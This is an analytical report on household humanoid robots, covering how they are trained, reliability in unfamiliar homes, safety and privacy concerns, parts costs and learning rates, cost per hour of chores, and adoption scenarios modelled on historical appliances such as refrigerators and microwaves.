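Most of these robots learn by imitation. A person controls the robot as it does a chore, often using a headset and hand controllers. A computer records the camera images and the robot's movements at each moment, along with an instruction such as "fold the towel". Engineers then train a model to reproduce the movements from the images and the instruction.

In its simplest form, training looks for the model π with the smallest total error over all the recorded moments *t*:

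Error = Σ ‖*a*ₜ − π(*o*ₜ, *l*)‖²

Here *o*ₜ stands for the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, *l* for the instruction, and *a*ₜ for the movement the person made. When the robot works alone, the model turns the current images into a short series of movements. The robot carries them out, takes new images and repeats. This lets it adjust when a towel slips, if its training has prepared it for something similar. But a small mistake can leave the towel in a position that never appeared in the demonstrations, which makes the next mistake more likely.

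Companies usually start with a model that has already learned from large collections of images and text, video, simulations or robot recordings, and then train it further on particular chores. The Toyota Research Institute compared a model of this kind with models trained on one task each, in 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones. According to Epoch AI, the general model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task.

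Zhu Zheng, GigaAI's chief scientist, told Shen and Du that robots can learn much of dancing and flipping in simulation, but that housework requires them to understand surroundings that keep changing. According to The Star's *Invasion of the home humanoid robots* (2025), 1X relies on the robot's own cameras and sensors for chores such as loading a dishwasher.

Companies put unfinished robots in people's homes so that the robots can learn from varied experience. In Freethink's *Humanoid helpers are now entering our homes*, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, argues that to get good at picking up a coffee cup, a robot should see as many different cups and settings as possible. 1X began in September 2024 by putting a NEO robot in a filmmaker's home for two days, where a remote operator used it to make coffee and hand over an egg.

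Progress can be faster than roboticists expect. In September 2025 Benjie Holson proposed a set of challenges for humanoid robots, including hanging up a dress shirt and opening a door with a key. Holson expected the challenges to take years, but Scientific American reports that a robot from a San Francisco company was meeting challenges within months. According to Epoch AI, Physical Intelligence usually needed less than nine hours of demonstrations per task, but its robots succeeded only about 52 percent of the time on average, and they took about five times as long as a person to use a key.

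### Results in unfamiliar homes

A good test of a household robot is whether it can do a chore in a home it was not trained in. The table lists the strongest such results in Epoch AI's review.

| Chore | Company | Success | Speed | New homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding clothes | Physical Intelligence | 95% for T-shirts and shorts, 75% for harder items such as jeans | about 5 times as long as a person for towels, at least 10 times for jeans | folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home |
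| Tidying a bedroom and making the bed | Physical Intelligence | often fails on the first try | slow, with video sped up as much as tenfold | yes, after training in about 104 homes |
| Wiping counters and storing kitchen items | Physical Intelligence | no overall rate | no clear figure | yes, for some demonstrations |
| Handling cutlery | Sunday | no overall rate | at least 4 times as long as a person | yes, according to the company |

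The companies did not report a separate folding success rate for new homes, so we can't assume that the robot folds 95 percent of T-shirts correctly in a house it has just entered. They also ran the tests themselves, chose which results to publish, and did not report how often a person had to step in.

A robot may adapt more easily to a new home than to changes in the state of the things in it. Physical Intelligence had not tested its robots on a nearly full dishwasher or on plates with different amounts of dried food. Figure's robot loaded a dishwasher, added detergent and started it, taking only somewhat longer than a person. But it couldn't handle forks and knives, and the company did not show it working in a new kitchen.

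The best evidence that these robots can work for long periods comes from businesses. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4 percent success rate and no human intervention. Epoch AI's estimate that it worked at 60 percent of a person's speed is probably too high, because the robot averaged about 100 seconds per napkin, which would mean a person needs about a minute. In a later commercial deployment, DYNA's robot folded more than 200,000 towels in three months, and 99 percent passed inspection.

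Cooking is much further off, partly because burned food can't be saved, whereas a robot can pick up a dropped shirt and start again. At the time of the review, no general-purpose robot had prepared a complete pasta dish or salad, including the chopping.

Buyers may accept a slow robot if it can work while the house is empty. Even if it takes two hours to fold one load of laundry, it saves its owner the whole chore. That saving disappears if someone has to stay nearby, as with the wringer washer. If a remote pilot controls the robot, slow work also means the pilot must be paid for more time.

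### Reliability over thousands of chores

Small error rates at each step compound over a long chore. Heating food, for example, took GigaAI's robot more than ten steps, and each step needed over a thousand rounds of training. Suppose a chore has 12 steps and the robot has the same chance of success at each. The table shows how often it would finish the chore, and how many failures a household would see in a year at five such chores a day.

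| Success at each step | Whole chore, one try per step | Whole chore, one retry per step | Failures a year with retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28% | 89% | 207 |
| 95% | 54% | 97% | 54 |
| 99% | 89% | 99.9% | 2 |

Retries help enormously, so failing on the first try is not necessarily a serious weakness. But the calculation assumes that the robot detects each mistake, has broken nothing, and is no more likely to fail the second time. If it wrongly registers a dripping tap as closed, for example, it won't try again.

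Epoch AI suggests that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability could find a large market even at about $20,000. That seems plausible if its failures are badly folded shirts, but much less so if one failure in ten is a broken glass or a flooded bathroom. A commercial laundry has staff who can refold the 1 percent of towels that don't pass, while at home the owner has to do it.

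Estimates differ on how long it will take to remove the remote helpers. Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told CBS that effective home cleaning was about a decade away. Tau hopes to need no technicians in two or three years. Tau has an interest in giving a short estimate, but Holson's challenges are a reason not to treat Goldberg's longer one as settled.

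### Safety around children

A humanoid can fall on someone, unlike a washing machine, which stays in one place, or a robot vacuum, which is too small to hurt many people. Goldberg warned that humanoids are heavier than they look and may thrash as they try to get up. They can also pinch a person who tries to lift them. Goldberg would not want one anywhere near a baby or child.

An industrial arm that loses power can lock its joints and stay still, but a two-legged robot falls over, so an emergency stop isn't enough to make it safe. Tau's technicians watch for people who get too close and can put the robot into a safety mode, in which it lies down on the floor. This protects a family only while a technician is watching and the connection works.

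1X has tried to make NEO's body less dangerous by keeping it fairly light, adding soft padding, and covering the joints so they can't trap a finger. 1X also lists a score below 250 on the Head Injury Criterion, a measure from car crash tests based on how sharply the head accelerates. The score depends on how fast the robot was moving and which part of it struck the head, but 1X's specifications don't include either. The score also doesn't cover other ways a robot could hurt someone, such as spilling a hot pan.

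ISO 13482, an international standard for personal care robots, has covered mobile robots that do tasks in the home since 2014. 1X does not mention it in its list of NEO's safety features. A standard can require a maker to assess hazards and limit forces, but meeting those requirements doesn't guarantee that a learned model will detect a toddler behind a laundry basket.

Insurance may be a more immediate obstacle. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide* (Alvy, 2026) describes the year the historian Emily Kate Genatowski spent living with a 60-kilogram humanoid robot that smashed dishes and that no company would insure. One person's experience doesn't show what insurers will do once robots are common, but a family would want to know who pays if its robot injures a visitor.

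### Privacy

To operate the robot remotely, Tau's technicians look through its two cameras, and the company keeps video to train its software. Goldberg pointed out that the cameras could record bills and receipts left on a table. When CBS asked about security, Koch answered that Tau had "full control" of the data because it owned the cameras, network and computers. This arrangement may reduce the risk from outside suppliers, but customers still have to rely on Tau's staff and rules.

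1X limits remote sessions to scheduled times, so owners can at least put away private papers first. GigaAI promised to collect data only with users' informed consent and to use it only for research and product improvement. Neither policy fully protects a child or guest who is in the room.

Families have let strangers clean their homes for centuries, so many may accept a remote pilot. But dislike of strangers handling dirty clothes probably helped home washers replace the power laundries. The robots also record video inside the home, which human cleaners don't usually do. Makers can't simply stop recording, because they need varied footage from real homes to make the pilot unnecessary.

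## What a home robot costs and how fast the cost is falling

NEO's $20,000 price is about 17 weeks' pay for a typical American worker. A refrigerator cost about 11 weeks' pay around 1930, when refrigerator ownership began to rise quickly. Several Chinese humanoids sell for less than NEO, but they are mostly smaller machines that can't do housework as sold. Their makers have also cut prices by accepting lower profits, so price cuts are a poor guide to how fast a capable home robot is getting cheaper to build.

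### What the parts cost

Analysts usually estimate a robot's bill of materials, which is the total cost of its parts. It leaves out assembly, software development, shipping and selling.

Bank of America Institute's *Physical AI, part 2* (2026) estimates that the parts for a Chinese-built humanoid cost $35,000 in 2025 and will cost less than $17,000 by 2030. Western companies that build a few robots for trials spend $90,000 to $100,000 on each, according to Fortune (2026). McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts parts at $30,000 to $150,000. The bank sells investment services and McKinsey sells advice to manufacturers, so both gain from interest in a growing industry, but we can't infer from this whether their cost figures are too high or too low.

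The table compares McKinsey's current shares with the bank's projection for 2030. The last column applies the bank's shares to a $17,000 robot.

| Part | McKinsey, now | Bank of America, 2030 | Cost in a $17,000 robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40–60% | 51% | $8,700 |
| Hands | counted under actuators and sensors | 19% | $3,200 |
| Sensors | 10–20% | 4% | $700 |
| Computer and controls | 10–15% | 10% | $1,700 |
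| Battery and power | 5–10% | 4% | $700 |
| Structure | 5–10% | not listed separately | – |
| Everything else | 10–15% | 12% | $2,000 |

An actuator is the unit of motor, gears and electronics that moves a joint, and a humanoid needs dozens of them. Actuators make up a little over 30 percent of the parts cost in elaborate humanoids and more than half in simple ones without dexterous hands, according to estimates from the market research firm Interact Analysis cited in *BOM Costs*, by the British robot maker Humanoid.

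The $35,000 figure began as a forecast for the end of 2025 in Bank of America Institute's *Humanoid robots 101* (2025). The analysts assumed 30 actuators, Chinese parts wherever possible, and hands with six degrees of freedom (independent movements). The bank says such a hand can do 60 to 70 percent of what a human hand can, which has 27 degrees of freedom.

Housework may need better hands than that. 1X's *NEO* page lists 22 degrees of freedom in each hand, or 44 of the robot's 75. Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, modeled the costs of cheap, mid-range and expensive humanoids, and its *Renaissance of hardware* calls flexible hands the biggest bottleneck. A robot that can handle cutlery and buttons could therefore cost more than the bank's estimate.

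The battery matters much less. NEO's holds 842 watt-hours, which at an illustrative $200 per kilowatt-hour would cost about $170.

None of these estimates gives a figure for assembly, but the accounts of Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1, provide a rough check. Its cost of sales, which includes labor and factory overheads as well as parts, came to about ¥62,000 per humanoid in the first nine months of 2025, or $9,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. That is a quarter of the bank's figure for parts alone, but Unitree's best-selling humanoid is the mid-sized G1, and its humanoids share some parts with the robot dogs it sells in much larger numbers.

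### Cheaper robots or simpler ones?

In the prices below, a change of model can easily look like a fall in price. The G1's launch price comes from Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges*. Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai* gives the G1's price in March 2026 and that of the cheaper R1 Air. *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes the Nori A3.

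| Date | Robot | Price | Approximate dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unitree H1, full-size | ¥593,400 on average | $85,000 |
| May 2024 | Unitree G1, mid-sized | from ¥85,000 | $12,000 |
| 2025 | Unitree R1 Air | from ¥29,900 | $4,300 |
| March 2026 | Unitree G1, mid-sized | from ¥85,000 | $12,000 |
| 2026 | 1X NEO | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| August 2026 | Nori A3 | $1,688 | $1,688 |

Unitree's lowest humanoid price fell by 95 percent in two years, but this is a comparison across three different machines, the H1, G1 and R1 Air. The G1 is the only model with prices at two dates, and its starting price did not change in almost two years.

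The Nori A3 is cheap partly because it is meant for buyers who want to train and customize a robot. Its San Francisco maker planned to assemble only 100 in its second batch. Hobbyists can spend even less by building a simpler robot. Hugging Face's *LeRobot Humanoid* describes an open design for a two-legged robot with 3D-printed components. The parts cost about $2,500.

In August 2026 the Chinese company EngineAI said that a humanoid able to do practical tasks now costs less than ¥100,000, or about $14,000, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). EngineAI makes humanoids, and "practical tasks" may not include housework.

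A better measure would adjust each price for what the robot can do, as economists have done for some older products. Adamopoulou and colleagues report that the quality-adjusted price of microwave ovens, which entered homes in the 1970s, fell by 60 percent by 1980. No similar series seems to exist for humanoids, and one would be hard to make while most of them can't finish a chore unaided.

We can separate falling costs from falling profits using Unitree's accounts. The company cut the average selling price of its humanoids to ¥167,600 in the first three quarters of 2025 to win market share, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). We calculated the last column below from Unitree's revenue and gross profit.

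| Period | Humanoids sold | Average price | Gross margin | Cost per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | ¥593,400 | 88% | ¥73,000 |
| 2024 | 410 | ¥260,700 | 68% | ¥82,000 |
| January–September 2025 | 3,551 | ¥167,600 | 63% | ¥62,000 |

Between 2024 and 2025, the average price of Unitree's robots fell by ¥93,000, but the average cost per robot fell by only ¥20,000. Nearly four-fifths of the fall in price was therefore a reduction in Unitree's gross profit per robot. The cost fell partly because Unitree sold a larger share of G1s, which are cheaper to make than the full-size H1.

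Washing machine prices fell in much the same way in the early 1930s. Unitree has a gross margin of 63 percent, so it could halve its prices again and still cover the cost of making each robot, though not its research or other overheads.

### Tariffs, magnets and memory chips

The cheapest parts come from China, so trade barriers could keep robots expensive elsewhere. In 2025 Sun reported in the South China Morning Post that analysts doubted Tesla could build its humanoid for $20,000 without Chinese suppliers. Unitree has warned investors that changes in American tariffs could hurt its overseas sales. If an importer passed on a 25 percent tariff in full, for example, Unitree's $13,500 G1 would cost about $16,900.

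Actuators also depend on powerful magnets made from rare-earth metals. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply of these metals. In April 2025 Bank of America's analysts did not expect the magnets to become a bottleneck in the near term. McKinsey has since reported that changes in export licensing have disrupted the market, and that Elon Musk said magnet shortages had affected production of Tesla's robot.

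Some mechanical parts may be just as hard to get. McKinsey expects shortages of the compact gearboxes used in robot joints and of roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Only a few companies make them precisely enough, and new production lines take a long time to set up. Ordinary motors, cameras and battery cells are much easier to get, because car and electronics factories already produce them in huge numbers.

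Memory chips became scarce in 2026 because AI data centers were buying so many. Android Authority reported in December that IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29 percent that year. Robots need memory too, but their prices should rise less. If the computer and controls make up 10 to 15 percent of a robot's parts cost, as McKinsey estimates, a 30 percent increase in their price would raise the total parts cost by only 3 to 4.5 percent.

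### The learning rate

Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) uses the standard formula:

*Y* = *aX*^*b*, with learning rate = 1 − 2^*b*

Here *X* is the number of units made so far, *Y* is the cost per unit, and *a* is the cost of the first unit. The exponent *b* is negative, so cost falls as production grows. If *b* is −0.152, then 2^*b* is 0.90 and the learning rate is 10 percent.

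For example, Bank of America's shipment figures add up to 23,000 humanoids in 2024 and 2025, at a parts cost of $35,000 per robot. At a learning rate of 10 percent, the cost would fall to $31,500 when total shipments reached 46,000, and to $28,350 at 92,000. Each doubling takes twice as many robots as the one before and saves fewer dollars per robot.

The bank's forecasts imply a learning rate of about 10 percent per doubling, though the bank doesn't state one. It expects the total number of humanoids to reach about 2.9 million by the end of 2030, which is seven doublings from 23,000, and the parts cost to fall to just under half its 2025 level. The table shows how many robots companies would have to build to reach $17,000 at other learning rates.

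| Learning rate | Humanoids built by the time parts cost $17,000 |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 400 million |
| 10% | about 2.7 million |
| 20% | about 220,000 |

Forecasting the date also requires forecasting sales, and the bank's forecast of 90,000 shipments in 2026 may be too high. Counterpoint Research counted just over 38,000 in the first three quarters, including about 16,000 in the third, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites a similar third-quarter estimate of 16,500 from another research firm. To reach 90,000, companies would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

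The learning rate cannot yet be measured because companies have changed their humanoids over time and have not published what they cost. Production has grown enough that it could otherwise support a rough estimate. Adding Counterpoint's count to the bank's gives a total of roughly 60,000 humanoids by September 2026, compared with about 3,000 at the end of 2024, which is more than four doublings.

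Unitree comes closest, but its learning rate is hard to estimate. Its cumulative humanoid sales grew from 415 at the end of 2024 to 3,966 by September 2025, a little over three doublings, while its cost per robot fell by about a quarter. This suggests a learning rate of about 8 percent per doubling. But Unitree also makes robot dogs, which gave it practice at making the parts they share with the humanoids. If we add the dogs it has sold since 2022, total production grew by only 1.4 doublings, and the estimate rises to about 18 percent. Both estimates also count any savings from the shift toward the smaller G1 humanoid as learning.

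Even a good estimate for humanoids might not apply to home robots, which companies have only begun to make. A home robot's gearboxes and hands could get much cheaper as production grows. Its battery cells and cameras probably won't, because manufacturers already make so many that robots add little to the total.

### The cost of an hour's chores

Subscribing to NEO costs $499 a month, or $5,988 a year. If the robot does ten hours of useful work a week, that is about $11.50 an hour. Buying the robot for $20,000 and using it for the same hours over five years comes to about $7.70 an hour, not counting repairs, electricity and remote operators.

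Electricity adds little to the cost of a home robot. NEO runs for four hours on its 842-watt-hour battery, so it uses about 210 watts, which costs about four cents an hour at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. *Models Matter* (2026) reports a similar 200 watts for an industrial robot arm and its controller. Electricity over that arm's lifetime would cost about $800, compared with $40,000 for the hardware.

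Repairs could cost far more. Home humanoids have no public repair record, but *CostNav* (2025), a study of sidewalk delivery robots, assumes that repairs cost 10 to 20 percent of the purchase price each year. At 15 percent, repairs to NEO would cost $3,000 a year. *CostNav* also assumes a delivery robot lasts only two years. If NEO lasted two years instead of five, the purchase price alone would come to about $19 an hour.

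In its specifications, 1X rates the drives that move NEO's joints for two million cycles at normal load, but for only 100,000 at three times that load. If a busy joint moved once every three seconds for ten hours a week, it would reach two million cycles in a little over three years. 1X says it can replace a drive in one day, but its specifications don't include a price.

Remote operators could cost more than the robot itself. *CostNav* uses a median wage of $24 an hour for an American operator and assumes that each operator looks after four delivery robots, which adds $6 an hour per robot. A robot that needs a full-time operator would add $24 an hour. In the table below, the last three columns include annual repairs at 15 percent of the purchase price.

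| Useful hours a week | Subscription | Purchase alone | Purchase and repairs | With a quarter of an operator | With a full-time operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $23.00 | $15.40 | $26.90 | $32.90 | $50.90 |
| 10 | $11.50 | $7.70 | $13.50 | $19.50 | $37.50 |
| 20 | $5.80 | $3.80 | $6.70 | $12.70 | $30.70 |
| 40 | $2.90 | $1.90 | $3.40 | $9.40 | $27.40 |

Using a robot more spreads the hardware cost over more hours, but it doesn't reduce the operator's hourly wage. With a full-time operator, even a robot that worked 40 hours a week would cost about $27 an hour, close to the $30 an hour that Tau charges for its piloted robots.

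If a 1X employee supervised a NEO for ten hours a week at $24 an hour, the wages would come to $1,040 a month, more than twice the subscription. Even if the employee could supervise four robots at once, the wages would still be $260 a month per robot. The current price can therefore cover only a little remote supervision.

These figures also hold only if an hour of the robot's work replaces an hour of a person's. In *Models Matter*, a robot arm running for 24 hours produced about 75 percent of what a worker produced in an eight-hour shift, so it worked at a quarter of the person's speed. If NEO were that slow, its ten hours a week would replace only two and a half hours of human work, and each of those hours would cost a subscriber $46. If it could work 40 hours a week without a pilot, the cost per hour of human work replaced would fall back to $11.50.

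### Weeks of work

Full-time American workers earned a median of about $1,200 a week in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table uses this wage for modern products and, as before, an illustrative $25 a week for older ones.

| Product and date | Price | Time price |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator, 1927 | $525 | 21 weeks |
| Refrigerator, 1929, as take-off began | $268 | 10.7 weeks |
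| Refrigerator, 1940, in about four in ten homes | over $146 | over 5.8 weeks |
| Washing machine, 1929, in about a fifth of homes | $113 | 4.5 weeks |
| Robot vacuum, 2026 | $490 | 0.4 weeks |
| Unitree G1, 2026 | $13,500 | 11.3 weeks |
| NEO, 2026 | $20,000 | 16.7 weeks |

NEO's time price is between the refrigerator's in 1927 and in 1929. The G1's is close to the refrigerator's at take-off, but the G1 doesn't do housework. The refrigerator is the best comparison because the washing machine and vacuum cleaner had no equally clear take-off before the Second World War, but it is only one case. British refrigerators cost about nine weeks' pay in 1951 and still spread slowly through the decade, so matching the American refrigerator's 1929 time price would not guarantee that home robots take off.

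The comparison may make robots look less affordable than they are, because many households now have two earners and spend a smaller share of their income on food. But it leaves out upkeep. Servicing an early refrigerator could cost about a week's pay each year. If NEO needed $3,000 of repairs a year, that would be two and a half weeks' pay.

To match the refrigerator's time price in 1929, a home robot would have to cost about $12,900 at today's wages. To match the 1940 figure, it would have to cost about $7,000. If prices fell in line with costs at a learning rate of 10 percent, starting from 60,000 humanoids, companies would have to build a total of about 1.1 million to reach the first price and 60 million to reach the second. At a learning rate of 20 percent, they would have to build about 240,000 and 1.6 million.

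Rising wages would also make NEO more affordable. If pay grew by 3.5 percent a year and the robot still sold for $20,000, its time price would fall to just under 12 weeks of work in ten years.

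## How fast home robots could spread

About a tenth of American homes had a television in 1950, and half had one by about 1954. Dishwashers took roughly 34 years to spread from a tenth of homes to half. If 1 percent of American homes have a general-purpose robot in 2035, adoption rates for past appliances suggest that anywhere from 4 percent to almost half could have one in 2050. The middle estimates are between about 13 and 28 percent.

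### Entertainment spread faster than housework machines

| Product | 10% of US homes | 50% | 90% | Years from 10% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 1950 | 1954 | 1963 | 4 |
| Radio | 1926 | 1931 | 1947 | 5 |
| Color television | 1966 | 1972 | 1986 | 6 |
| Microwave oven | 1979 | 1986 | not by 2001 | 7 |
| Refrigerator | 1931 | 1944 | 1959 | 13 |
| Washing machine | 1922 | mid-1940s | not by 2011 | about 23 |
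| Vacuum cleaner | 1921 | 1950 | 1970 | 29 |
| Dishwasher | 1963 | 1997 | not by 2001 | 34 |

The television dates come from Nielsen figures in National Media Spots' *Total and TV Households*. Most of the microwave and dishwasher dates come from *Appliances in U.S. Households, Selected Years, 1980-2001*. The dates for radio, color television and the dishwasher's first 10 percent come from The Pietist Schoolman's *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012), a blog post whose writer read some of them off a low-resolution graph. The rest follow from ownership figures given earlier. Many dates are estimates that assume steady growth between two surveys, so they could be wrong by several years.

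Some published dates are much further off. According to the blog post, the washing machine reached half of homes in 1964, although 61 percent of urban families already had one in 1947. The 1964 date may cover only automatic machines.

Bowden and Offer report in *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* that housework appliances had spread more slowly than entertainment goods in both the United States and Britain since the 1920s. They say this was partly because radios and televisions weren't associated with one sex, and because rapid technical progress kept making electronic entertainment cheaper. According to Sugg Ryan, they also partly blame the low value that households placed on women's time. Scott and Pavlisa add that people enjoy an hour of entertainment much more than an hour of work saved, and that a husband might put his own entertainment before his wife's housework.

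*Growing, Growing, Gone* (Golder and Tellis, 2004), a later study of 30 kinds of product, supports the general pattern. It found that sales of leisure products tended to grow faster than those of other products, while sales of time-saving products tended to grow more slowly and for longer.

The microwave is an exception among time-saving kitchen appliances because it spread almost as fast as color television. It sits on a counter and plugs into an ordinary outlet, whereas a built-in dishwasher needs plumbing and a permanent space. A home robot also needs no installation, but it costs far more than a microwave.

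The economist Ben Fine criticized Bowden and Offer's explanation in 1999, and in *Consumption for Historians* (2022) he repeats the objection that they relied on "a timeless calculus of household efficiency and utility". He argues that a machine becomes a household appliance only under particular social and economic conditions, so researchers should study how companies design, make and sell each product, and what it means to its buyers.

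The history of the washing machine supports Fine, since its sales depended on door-to-door salesmen, commercial laundries and the low wages of Black laundresses in the South, none of which follows from the number of hours a washer saves. However, Fine's criticism concerns only the reasons for the different speeds, so forecasters can still use the speeds as a range of possible outcomes. They shouldn't assume that every housework machine must spread slowly, because conditions such as the value of women's time have changed a great deal since the 1920s.

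### Two formulas for an adoption curve

The simplest formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

*P*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *P*(*t*) is penetration in year *t*, *L* is the ceiling, *k* measures the speed, and *m* is the year when penetration reaches half the ceiling. The constant e is about 2.718.

Adoption takes 4.39/*k* years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 percent, adoption takes 4.60/*k* years to rise from 1 to 50 percent, about 5 percent longer. So if the first rise takes 8, 20 or 40 years, the second takes about 8, 21 or 42 years, respectively.

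We can replace these illustrative speeds with real ones by finding the curve that passes through two known ownership figures for each product.

| Product | Years of the two figures | Assumed ceiling | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 1950 and 1960 | 98% | 10 |
| Microwave oven | 1980 and 1990 | 90% | 12 |
| Refrigerator | 1929 and 1960 | 100% | 24 |
| Vacuum cleaner | 1920 and 1971 | 100% | 47 |
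| Dishwasher | 1963 and 2001 | 60% | 46 |
| Dishwasher | 1963 and 2001 | 100% | 72 |

The two rows for the dishwasher use the same ownership figures, but changing the assumed ceiling adds 26 years. So a forecaster can't accurately measure how fast a product spreads without knowing where its ownership will level off.

The Bass model, named after the marketing researcher Frank Bass, adds a reason for the curve's shape. It assumes that some people buy a product on their own initiative and others because they see that people already have it:

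*n* = (*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*)

*F* is the share of eventual owners who have already bought the product, and *n* is the rate at which that share is growing per year. The number *p* measures how readily people buy without any influence from owners, and *q* measures how strongly existing owners influence the rest. If *t* is the number of years since launch, the formula gives:

*F*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p* + *q*)*t*)) / (1 + (*q*/*p*)e^(−(*p* + *q*)*t*))

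Penetration is *F* multiplied by the ceiling *L*. Suppose *q* is 0.4. If *p* is 0.01, half of the eventual owners have bought after about 9 years. If *p* is only 0.001, it takes about 15 years, even though owners are just as persuasive. A product with few eager first buyers can therefore take years longer to get started.

Home robots have no sales record from which to estimate *p* and *q*, so the scenarios below use the logistic formula and treat the starting date separately.

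### Do newer products spread faster?

The best-known evidence that newer household products spread faster than older ones comes from *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* (Van den Bulte, 2000), which covers 31 electrical household products in the United States between 1923 and 1996. It estimates that a product that reached 5 percent of homes in 1946 took 13.8 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its adoption ceiling, while one that reached 5 percent in 1980 took 6.9 years.

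The average value of *k* rose by about 0.09 per decade. If that continued, a robot that reached 5 percent of homes in 2040 would go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in less than four years. But Van den Bulte found that rising purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale explained almost all the differences in speed. No trend remained after accounting for these factors, so a recent launch date is not in itself a reason to expect fast adoption.

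Sood and Van den Bulte (2016), in *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World?*, describe the earlier research as mixed, with several studies finding little or no acceleration. Some of the studies that found acceleration may have exaggerated it. For example, researchers who treat the first year with sales data as the launch year leave out the slow years before the data begin.

Their own data cover 15 products in 86 countries from 1977 to 2010. Adoption sped up on average, and this was clearer in the time taken to reach 50 percent of homes than in the time taken to reach 10 percent. The acceleration to 10 percent disappeared once they accounted for how long ago each product had reached 1 percent. They also found that income growth was associated with faster adoption of electronics but not of home appliances. Home robots are built like electronics but do the work of appliances, so it isn't clear which result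 applies to them.

Sood and Van den Bulte also discuss a 2010 study by Comin and Hobijn, which covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that newer technologies arrived in each country sooner after their invention. The study measured these delays by assuming that the adoption curve had the same shape in every country, so its result concerns when a technology starts to spread, not how quickly it goes from a few homes to most of them. The technologies were also mainly ones used in production, not consumer goods. The study therefore doesn't prove that everything now spreads faster, although it is sometimes taken as proof.

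Radio is a counterexample to the idea that each new technology spreads faster than the last. *Regarding the graph of technological adoption* (2008) describes a ranking in which radio reached 80 percent of American homes faster than the microwave, the videocassette recorder, color television or the cellphone. The ranking is based on a graph that its designer admitted was "guesstimate-y", but the table of dates above also shows radio's early lead.

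### When take-off might come

Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, studied how long new household products took to take off. The 16 kinds of product introduced after the Second World War took six years on average. At take-off, on average, 1.7 percent of households owned the product, and its price had fallen to 63 percent of the launch price. Products introduced before the war took 18 years on average, though many of them depended on homes getting electricity.

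If we count NEO's planned 2026 deliveries as the launch, take-off six years later would be in 2032. At 63 percent of its launch price, NEO would cost $12,600, very close to the $12,900 at which a robot would cost as many weeks' pay as a refrigerator did in 1929. The match is partly luck, but both methods suggest that NEO's price would have to fall by more than a third.

Robots may not fit these averages well, because many of the products took off at prices near $1,000, $500 or $100. Even in today's money, probably few of them cost as much as $12,600.

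A product's launch date is also hard to determine. Sood and Van den Bulte note that three studies of the microwave gave launch dates up to 11 years apart. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) defines incubation time as the time between a product's invention and its major market introduction. A robot that needs a remote pilot for much of its work may still be in that period. The roboticist Ken Goldberg expects it to take about a decade before robots can clean a home well. If the real launch comes only then, six more years would put take-off in about 2042.

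### Published forecasts and the number of robots

The United States had 125.5 million households in 2020, according to National Media Spots, so putting a robot in 1 percent of them would take about 1.25 million robots. That is roughly 20 times the number of humanoids companies had shipped worldwide, for all purposes, by September 2026.

Bank of America's analysts forecast that the worldwide total of humanoid robots will reach about 2.9 million by the end of 2030. Even if a quarter of them went to homes in the United States, fewer than 0.6 percent of American homes would have one. The forecast includes humanoids in factories and warehouses, but it may leave out household robots on wheels.

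The bank estimates sales of 90,000 in 2026, and sales would have to double every year after that to reach its total. Actual sales for 2026 look closer to 60,000, which would raise the required growth to 2.3-fold a year. Sales of the products that Golder and Tellis studied typically grew by 45 percent a year for eight years after take-off. Faster growth is possible for a while, because sales more than quintupled on average at take-off itself. Still, the bank's forecast requires much faster sustained growth than new household products usually achieve.

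Robot companies have an even more direct interest in optimistic numbers than the bank does. Tau's goal of 1,000 cleanings a week in San Francisco by 2027 is a sales target, and meeting it would mean serving at most 1,000 homes a week. Goldberg and the research group Epoch AI don't sell home robots, but neither has forecast how many homes will own one.

We can use production to check the starting date. If one humanoid in four went to an American home, companies would have to build about 5 million in total before 1 percent of American homes had one. Starting from sales of 60,000 in 2026, they would pass that total in 2032 if sales doubled every year, and in 2035 if sales grew by 45 percent a year.

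### Adoption scenarios

The middle scenario assumes that robots reach 1 percent of American homes in 2035, spread at the refrigerator's speed and level off at 60 percent. The ceiling is a guess, but past products give it some support. In Golder and Tellis's study, sales stopped growing, on average, when 34 percent of the population owned the product. That was about half of the eventual level, which implies a typical ceiling of nearly 70 percent. The middle scenario uses 60 percent because robots are expensive and some families will not want one.

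We set *m* = *s* + ln(*L* − 1)/*k*, with *L* in percent, so that each curve passes through 1 percent in year *s*. In the middle scenario, *k* is 0.184 and *m* is 2057, the year when robots would reach 30 percent of homes. Each of the next six rows changes one assumption. The late start of 2044 adds the 18-year wait for prewar products to a 2026 launch.

| Scenario | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
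| Middle: refrigerator's speed, 60% ceiling, 1% in 2035 | 2% | 13% | 38% |
| Microwave's speed | 6% | 48% | 60% |
| Vacuum cleaner's speed | 2% | 4% | 9% |
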